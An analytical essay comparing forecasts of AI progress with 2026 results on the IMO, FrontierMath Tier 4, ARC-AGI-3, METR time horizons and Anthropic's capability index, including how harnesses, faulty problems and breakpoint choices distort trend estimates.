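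How surprising the gold medal was also depends on the date of the forecast. In July 2024 Google announced that its specialised systems had reached silver-medal standard on that year's problems. By early 2025 the market stood above 80%, so a gold medal would surprise its traders by only about 0.3 bits. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues that the medal was an incremental step. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The five problems that the models solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50, a rating Chen had given to only two other Olympiad problems since 2000. AlphaProof, Google's system from 2024, had already solved a problem rated 40, and another Google model had solved one rated 30 in May 2025.

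On this reading, the 2025 Olympiad was a poor measure of progress because it had no problems between medium and extremely hard. Reliability did improve, as Epoch AI grants, since each company's model had only one submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap. The argument doesn't change how the 2022 forecasts should be judged, because the systems that made the medal look incremental had themselves arrived within the previous year or so.

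Some years' Olympiad papers are easier for machines than others. Christiano wrote in 2022 that with four attempts, an AI was fairly likely to get one easy paper, which would account for most of its chance of gold. He had therefore said that he would change his views less if an AI won gold in some years without solving the hardest problems. In 2025 neither company's model solved the sixth problem.

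## FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3: from near zero to near full marks in months

Epoch AI, which judged the Olympiad gold an incremental step, also has a much harder mathematics test, FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, which has 50 research-level problems. The hardest would take a specialist several days. A model can reason at length and run code, but it submits a single answer to each problem and gets one point or none.

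On the day of the announcement, the best score was 6%, from OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved 3 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that most leading models solved none. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems in a corrected version of the set. Epoch AI reports the scores in between in *FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5 Pro, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* for Gemini 3 Pro and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* for GPT-5.4 Pro.

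| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% | original |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

A later OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 100% in a test that Epoch AI began on 29 September, according to LLM Reference, a site that republishes Epoch AI's data.

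ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, reports that the foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public completed every level the first time they saw the game.

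The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the AI used, then squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions, an AI that uses 20 gets 25% for the level. One that uses 50, the most the foundation allows, gets 4%. Later levels count for more.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score, standard harness |
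|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| About 1 June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test and determines, among other things, what the model can remember between turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both the 62.7% and a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same day with a different harness. The June score comes from Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a repost of the foundation's message, and the Opus 5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

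### What people expected

Published forecasts for either test are scarce. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* was a play-money market with eleven traders on the best score at the end of 2025. At one point in the second half of that year, they gave a 50% chance to a score between 10% and 20%, 28% to one between 20% and 30%, and about 18% to anything higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, which fell in the range they had given a 50% chance, so the surprise was one bit.

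While the markets on 2025 scores were still open, traders in another Manifold market gave a 55% chance that an AI would score above 85% on FrontierMath before 2028. Astra passed that mark on the hardest tier in September 2026. Even if it did so on the whole benchmark, the surprise would be only 0.9 bits, because the market had no separate probability for 2026.

The closest thing to a forecast for ARC-AGI-3 comes from ARC Prize, which made the test. It recalls expecting, before the launch, that an AI would need far more actions than a person even on games it could solve. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now thinks that models either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people do. It gave no probability beforehand, so the size of the surprise can't be measured.

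### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose a model's ability and a problem's difficulty are both numbers on one scale, and the model solves the problem with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability. Suppose every problem in a test has difficulty 4 and the best model's ability rises by 2 a year, from 1 to 7. The score is 5% in the first year, 27% in the second, 73% in the third and 95% in the fourth. A forecaster who extends a straight line through the first two scores predicts 49% for the third year, which is 24 points too low, even though ability has grown at a constant rate.

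The results are different for a test whose problems vary widely in difficulty. The last column of the table shows such a test, with equal numbers of problems at difficulties 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the average difficulty is still 4.

| Best model's ability | All problems at difficulty 4 | Difficulties from 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 21% |
| 3 | 27% | 40% |
| 5 | 73% | 60% |
| 7 | 95% | 79% |

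The score on the mixed test rises by 19 or 20 points every year, so a straight-line forecast works. Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 are probably closer to the uniform test. Epoch AI chose Tier 4's problems for being exceptionally hard, and the foundation put ARC-AGI-3's easier games in the public set, which doesn't count towards the official score.

The formula can also be reversed to turn a score into a distance from the 50% point, because the natural logarithm of P ÷ (1 − P) equals ability minus difficulty. For ARC-AGI-3 this is only a rough guide, since its score isn't simply the share of problems solved. On this scale, the five models in the table stand at −5.3, −4.2, −2.5, −0.8 and +0.5. The step from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would be barely visible on a chart, is 1.1 units, compared with 1.4 for the step from 30.2% to 62.7%.

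The shape of the scale partly explains why progress looked flat in the spring and explosive in the summer, but progress on this test also sped up in early summer. The best model gained about half a unit a month from March to June, almost two a month from June to late July, and about one a month after that.

### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model, is based on the same formula. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. There Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) predict a model's score on a benchmark as

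score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α × (C − D))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises with capability. α is larger when a benchmark's problems are closer to equally hard. The researchers collected 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and found the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit them. Because only the difference between *C* and *D* matters, they had to choose a zero point, and they used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark.

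This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, if other models link the tests they did take. An early model scores zero on FrontierMath and a recent one gets nearly everything right on WinoGrande, so neither test can distinguish models across the whole range, but a chain of overlapping tests can. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The calculation uses no dates, yet the capability of the best models rises in roughly a straight line, by about 0.55 a year. The ECI is the same quantity on a different numerical scale.

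Ho and colleagues tested the line by fitting a trend to the best models up to September 2024 and extending it for a year. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that set a new record after the cut-off was a *reasoning model*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues had picked the date because such models were just appearing, which made it about the worst time to forecast from the past trend.

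That is a good result for trend extrapolation, though it is a single test by the people who built the scale. They also found signs that growth had sped up. In their best fit, the slope rises in April 2024 from 0.35 a year to 0.69. This change may not be real, because the same procedure found one in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

A small error in forecasting a model's capability can become a large error in forecasting its score on one benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has an α of 5 and a forecaster expects next year's best model to match the benchmark's difficulty exactly, for a score of 50%. If the model turns out 0.34 better, which is what the steeper slope adds in a year, it will score 85%.

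The method also doesn't help much with a test that no model can do yet. When every score is close to zero, many different difficulties fit the data about equally well, and Ho and colleagues think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. At ARC-AGI-3's release, the best model scored 0.5% and the fourth-best 0.1%. By the backwards formula those scores are 1.6 units apart, more than the distance from 30% to 63%, but luck on a few levels could produce the difference. A forecaster in March 2026 had very little evidence about whether the 50% point was four months or four years away.

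### Corrected problems

In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. An earlier check of a random sample had suggested that about one in twenty needed correcting. The repaired benchmark of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of all problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, 19 were faulty, and Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7. Scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that relayed the news.

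Repairing the faulty problems could account for almost all of Astra's lead over the earlier trend. A straight line through the original scores of o4-mini (6%) and GPT-5.4 Pro (38%) rises about 4 points a month and reaches 61% in September 2026, so Astra's 97.6% is nine months ahead of it. But suppose that models never got credit for a faulty problem, so that all 18 of GPT-5.4 Pro's correct answers were on the 31 sound ones. It then solved 58% of the sound problems, and o4-mini solved 10%. A line through these adjusted scores rises 6 points a month and reaches 94% in September 2026, which is close to Astra's score.

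This adjustment is the most generous one possible, and the truth is probably between the two lines. In November 2025, Epoch AI also let models use ten times as much text per problem, which must have helped later models somewhat.

The errors also cast doubt on an earlier estimate of the limit of what models could do. In 2025 Epoch AI combined all its runs and found that the models had together solved 57% of FrontierMath. It guessed that rerunning the same models, however many times, would never get past 70%. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%, so the errors may partly explain that ceiling.

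OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems in Tier 4, including their solutions. If it had trained on them, its models should do better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI withholds. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse, solving 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20, though the difference could be chance.

### Two harnesses

The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness carries forward only the notes a model wrote on earlier turns. The Provider Adapter, which ARC Prize also used for Astra, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations to fit the context window. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%, respectively. The adapter runs also cost less.

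Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the two models had used different harnesses. According to The Decoder, a news site, OpenAI had reported 38.3% for Sol with two settings changed so that Sol, like Astra, kept its reasoning and condensed its history. These figures can be used to divide the 92-point gap between harness and model. If one changes the harness first, it accounts for 31 points and the model for 62. If one changes the model first, it accounts for 55 and the harness for 37. The division is approximate because OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself, outside the official setup, but the model accounts for most of the gap either way.

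Scores with harnesses had also been an early hint of the rise. The foundation's paper describes a version of one game on which Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that outside researchers had designed for games of this kind. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. By 18 May, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a self-reported 63.1% on the public games, when no official score had reached 2%. The public games are easier and developers can prepare for them, so nobody could infer the autumn's official score directly from that list. But anyone following it had reason to doubt that official scores would stay near zero for long.

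### Gains that scoring does not explain

Even after these allowances, the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 is large. ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but does not call it generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and a clear end.

Part of the improvement may come from training on similar tasks. The foundation suspects that developers have, deliberately or not, trained models on many puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. When it examined Google's Gemini 3, the model used the correct colour for each number in a puzzle although the prompt did not explain the code. To limit this problem in ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games unlike the public ones. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not explained Opus 5's improvement, and that training aimed at such tasks was a plausible cause. Scores on MATH also rose quickly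 once companies began to work on it.

OpenAI's own results suggest that the improvement from Sol to Astra was uneven. The score rose from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific computer work, but only from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, a biology test, and from 72.7% to 74.1% on DeepSWE, a programming test. All three had room for improvement, so a general rise in ability should have raised all three scores noticeably. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. In their data, Claude models do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. An index that averages over such differences can stay near its trend while a particular skill improves sharply, as happened with GPT-3's arithmetic. The 2026 readings, discussed below with Claude Mythos Preview, show whether the index stayed near its trend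 this time.

Test makers also tend to leave out problems that current models can solve, so a new benchmark nearly always starts close to zero, where scores are least useful for predicting how long it will last. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom introduce a harder test of 68 mathematical questions that were still open in August 2026. A model has to settle each one with a proof that a computer can check. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 but 3% on this test.

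## Task time horizons: a steady trend with a misjudged growth rate

A test scored out of 100 stops being informative once models reach the top of its scale, as happened with Tier 4 within fourteen months. METR avoids a fixed ceiling by measuring AI systems in human working time. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In principle, one scale can cover models that manage anything from half-minute jobs to month-long projects, so the series is long enough to test a forecast based on its trend.

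### How METR measures a horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. It pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do each task as quickly as they can, and uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent (a model connected to tools, such as a way to run code) then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, with success rate falling as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

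The curve can be written as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If β is 1, the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. A model with a horizon of four hours then completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, which METR also publishes, is one hour.

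A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every 12-hour task. On tasks of an hour and a half to three hours, close to its measured horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each project, and somebody who already knew it would be quicker.

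### The series since GPT-4

The first four rows of the table come from METR (2026), which re-estimated its main models in January 2026 on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. In March, METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 5.3 hours to the 4.9 listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last row comes second-hand from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by The Information on METR's newest measurements, made with a different set of tasks.

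| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
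| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the range of the tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | not given |

The intervals widen sharply towards the bottom. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and by 2026 it was running out of them. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, so the other lengths are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the set nearly saturated. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, told readers that "extremely noisy" was meant literally.

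### Seven months or four?

METR's founding paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up since 2024. If the doubling time fell to four months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 8 in one year and 512 in three, compared with 3.3 and 35 at seven months.

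The next table gives the doubling times that METR published in January 2026 for its old and new task sets. The last column uses each doubling time to project the trend to the end of 2026, starting from Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 4.8 hours on the old set.

| Models included | Task set | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | both | 196 days | 3.6 times | 20 hours |
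| Since 2023 | old | 165 days | 4.6 times | 26 hours |
| Since 2023 | new | 131 days | 6.9 times | 40 hours |
| Since 2024 | old | 109 days | 10 times | 62 hours |
| Since 2024 | new | 89 days | 17 times | 110 hours |

The forecasts differ by more than a factor of five although they all start from the same model. Some of the spread comes from the choice of starting year, and some from the tasks. On the new task set, the time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It gives no interval for the fits that start in 2024, and a single year's growth rate is hard to estimate precisely. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that the doubling time in 2024 was possibly four months. A month later, Greenblatt's *My AGI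 timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated about 185 days (six months) for 2024 and about 135 days for 2025.

The fastest slopes are also suspect. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for AI rose steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly harder. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes on METR's new task set, so a line fitted from 2024 starts within this easier range and comes out too steep.

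Starting after the easy stretch gives a fairer rate. From o3 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 2 hours to 12 in just under ten months, doubling every 115 days. But the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of 212 days, which is the old seven-month pace. In February 2026, nobody could have told from those two models whether growth had sped up.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

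Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) revisits a forecast she published on 14 January, before she began writing as a member of METR's staff. She predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by 31 December, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. She thought METR might not be able to measure a horizon as long as 40 hours.

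She started from the long-run trend. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and Opus 4.5's was about five hours, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because she knew that recent growth might be faster. That median corresponds to a doubling time of about 174 days. Her 80th percentile corresponds to 132 days, which is close to Greenblatt's figure for 2025 and almost exactly the figure for the period since 2023 that METR published two weeks after her forecast. She therefore put the chance that the rate since 2024 would continue at less than 20%, even on the old task set, where that rate was slower.

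Three weeks after her forecast, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Half of the doublings she had expected for the year seemed to have happened already. Starting from Opus 4.5, the 196-day trend predicts 6.4 hours for a model released at that time, and the 89-day trend predicts 8.9. The 12-hour estimate puts Opus 4.6 about six months ahead of the 196-day trend, but the bottom of the interval puts it nearly two months behind, and the top almost two years ahead. Both predictions fall within the interval, so most of the apparent jump could have been noise.

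Cotra didn't take the number literally either. She was persuaded by how few hard tasks remained unsolved. The set had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run), which would take a person weeks or months, though the agents needed very precise specifications. She found it hard to believe that after ten more months of such progress, agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

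That revision corrected the slope, because nearly all of the ten-month period she was forecasting lay ahead. She had the evidence for a steeper slope in January but had given it little weight. The noisy February result mainly prompted her to reconsider it. By May, METR had added Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so the year's record had passed her 20th percentile.

She also doubts that the scale will mean the same thing for longer tasks. Several people can usually split up a month-long project, but not a one-hour bug fix, where each step depends on the last. She suspects that many projects lasting years are bundles of shorter ones. If so, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size by dividing the work among themselves. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. Even so, a horizon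 of a thousand hours might not be ten times as hard to reach as one of a hundred.

### Horizons on real work

Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) argues that the steep trend describes benchmark performance and little else. Using records of AI agents' work on real tasks inside AI companies, he finds 80% success horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

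The size of those gaps depends on how the comparison is made. Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons instead of using METR's measurements, applying a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Part of the gap is expected because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. If that full factor applied, the remaining gaps would still be large, at three- or fourfold.

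His claim about slow growth is more important, because a constant gap would not change the doubling time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November update of its internal figures, reports that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. One can estimate rough horizons by treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and fitting the curve from METR's method to each month's two success rates.

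| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail but no more dependable on short ones, so their success rate fell less steeply as tasks got longer. Naam used the 80% figure and found slow growth, but the 50% figure would have shown fast growth. METR says its own 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so real work seems to differ from the benchmark in this respect.

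The bottom row is the weakest because it extrapolates a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. It matches Naam's adjusted figure, but that may be luck. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give their agents, so if they hand over vaguer work as they trust the agents more, the success rate will understate the improvement. Success rates also differed by type of work, at 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% for those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

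Other critics object to the benchmark itself. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are contrived and its human sample is small and biased. For example, the tasks never require an agent to work with others, and few penalize mistakes. If METR's testers were equally slow on every task, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, and the doubling time would still be right. Errors that grow with task length would distort the trend, and METR's guesses at how long its longest tasks take people could contain such errors.

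Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress since the arrival of reasoning models on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in these fields, which suits *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a model tries a task many times and learns from its successful attempts. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is hard to check, which helps to explain why real work may lag.

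### METR's update of November 2026

METR had already warned that its tasks were much cleaner than paid work and that agents did worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. In November it tried to measure some of what was missing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new evaluations, which include longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports two results on judgement. METR's staff thought none of the new AI evaluations that models designed were useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

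Even there, METR saw improvement, rating Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, a task on which models had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the verdict that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Naam's objection therefore holds for the step from time horizons to the automation of research.

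Cotra's forecast was narrower because it concerned METR's own number, which kept growing on checkable tasks. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about a working week for Astra. If a week is 40 hours, the horizon rose twentyfold from o3 to Astra in sixteen and a half months, doubling every 117 days. That is almost the same rate as from o3 to Opus 4.6, so the February estimate was probably about right despite its very wide interval. The comparison is imprecise, since the new tasks may not match the old ones exactly and the Astra figure is rounded and third-hand. But extending the slow trend from Opus 4.5 to Astra's release gives 13 hours and extending the fast one gives 44, so a horizon of about 40 hours fits the fast trend much better.

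Astra is about ten months ahead of the 196-day trend, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. The surprise was also small. Cotra had put about a 20% chance on 40 hours or more, so if the year's record stayed at one work week, her surprise would be 2.3 bits. At the 3.6-month rate, a model released at the end of December would reach about 85 hours, so her March guess of over 100 hours would be slightly too high.

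The miss came from a change in growth rate around 2024, when horizons began to double faster. They have grown at a fairly steady pace since. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January data, attributes the faster pace to growing spending on reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a large share of computing budgets. METR's November figures don't yet show that slowdown. METR's separate report on Anthropic, which Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

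When Cotra made her forecast, she could have seen that growth had sped up. METR had raised the possibility ten months earlier, and the old task set already gave a 109-day doubling time for models since 2024. Extending that trend would have given her a median of 62 hours.

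## Claude Mythos Preview and the pace of progress at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the model led some observers to think that progress had sped up again, as it had around 2024. Because the model was skilled at attacking software, Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, who were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

Anthropic tracks its models on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI combines a different set of benchmarks, some of them internal, so its scores don't match Epoch AI's. The scores of Anthropic's best models had risen in a nearly straight line, at about 15 points a year. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, scores about 153, and Mythos Preview scores about 161. That eight-point gain took two months, compared with about six at the earlier rate.

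### Choosing a breakpoint

To estimate the speed-up, Anthropic fitted one line to its best models before a chosen date, the *breakpoint*, and another to those after it, then divided the second slope by the first. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a speed-up of 1.86 times. With the same models and the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a speed-up of 4.28 times.

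A little arithmetic shows why they differ so much. Suppose the old trend rises by *r* points a year and a new model stands *J* points above it. If the faster growth began *T* years before that model, then

speed-up = 1 + *J* ÷ (*r* × *T*).

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and refitted its trend. The new trend line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. The table applies the formula to those two numbers.

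| Assumed start of the faster growth | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 24 months before Mythos Preview | 1.2 times |
| 12 months before | 1.4 times |
| 4.5 months before (about Opus 4.5) | 2.1 times |
| 2 months before (Opus 4.6) | 3.6 times |

The formula is simpler than Anthropic's fit and doesn't reproduce its figures exactly, but in both, a later assumed start gives a larger speed-up, and there is no upper limit. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the second line depends on only two record-setting models, so any error in either score directly changes the slope.

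The model's 5.8-point lead over the old trend does not depend on the breakpoint. At 13.6 points a year, that lead equals about five months of progress, far too little to count as a discontinuity. The speed-up would matter far more, but only if later models stayed on the steeper line.

Opus 4.7, the first model after Mythos Preview, was just one point above the old trend, which is within the margin of error. This is weak evidence of a return to normal, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and set no record. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models, larger than the Opus line. If so, some of its gain came from a jump in inputs. Anthropic credited the gain to its human researchers and gave no details.

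### Ahead of whose trend?

Anthropic's chart includes only its own models. Point Estimate's blog post *How good is Mythos?*, written about four weeks after the announcement, puts Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of the trend on that chart, but only one or two months ahead of a trend through every company's best models.

For the second comparison, the blogger had to estimate the model's score on Epoch AI's public index because Epoch AI hadn't been able to test it. One estimate used Epoch AI's own benchmarks and gave 160.35, about a month ahead, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Another swapped in some better benchmarks and gave 161.5, two months ahead. Opus 4.6 had scored 155.2 on the public index, so the estimated gain to Mythos Preview was five or six points, compared with eight on Anthropic's version.

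Ramez Naam also converted the score to the public scale, and he read the jump as Claude catching up with rival models. Ryan Greenblatt disputes Naam's analysis, and at least one of the converted scores, for an older Claude model, doesn't match the published one. Still, Naam's reading agrees with Point Estimate's figures. A company that has fallen behind the leaders can improve unusually fast for a while even if the leaders' pace doesn't change.

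Anthropic's jump can therefore be large while the field's is small. The trend across all companies is the better guide to how good the best available AI will be next year, but a single company's trend may be more useful for judging whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says he would watch Anthropic's index most closely, because he thinks skill at long programming tasks matters more for starting such a feedback loop.

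Point Estimate also dated every other model by its general release but Mythos Preview by its announcement, because the public still couldn't use it. Companies often show results or give a few customers access weeks or months before a general release. Dating Mythos Preview two months later would erase a lead of one or two months.

Some of the model's best scores may also be partly due to memorized solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, ten months ahead of the trend. But OpenAI had already found that at least 82 of them were faulty, mostly because the tests rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, so Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the faulty ones. It may have done so by luck or good guesses, or because it had seen the solutions in training.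 On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to prevent this, it was about three months ahead of the trend.

### Two measures of hacking skill

Estimates differ most on cybersecurity, the reason Anthropic had held the model back. Point Estimate fitted a trend to each of several cyber tests and estimated the model's lead on each. The median lead was 0.75 months, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 had a lead of 1.36 months. A few weeks later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval from three to thirteen, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

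Part of the gap comes from the existence of two Mythos Previews. Some testers had an early version from partway through development, and its cyber skills were close to GPT-5.5's. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. Point Estimate's post reports that no model had finished the harder of the UK AI Security Institute's two simulated network attacks. By June, Epoch AI could report that the April version had finished it in three of ten attempts. (The institute, a government body that tests leading models, judged in May that the newest models were running ahead of its earlier trend on cyber tasks.)

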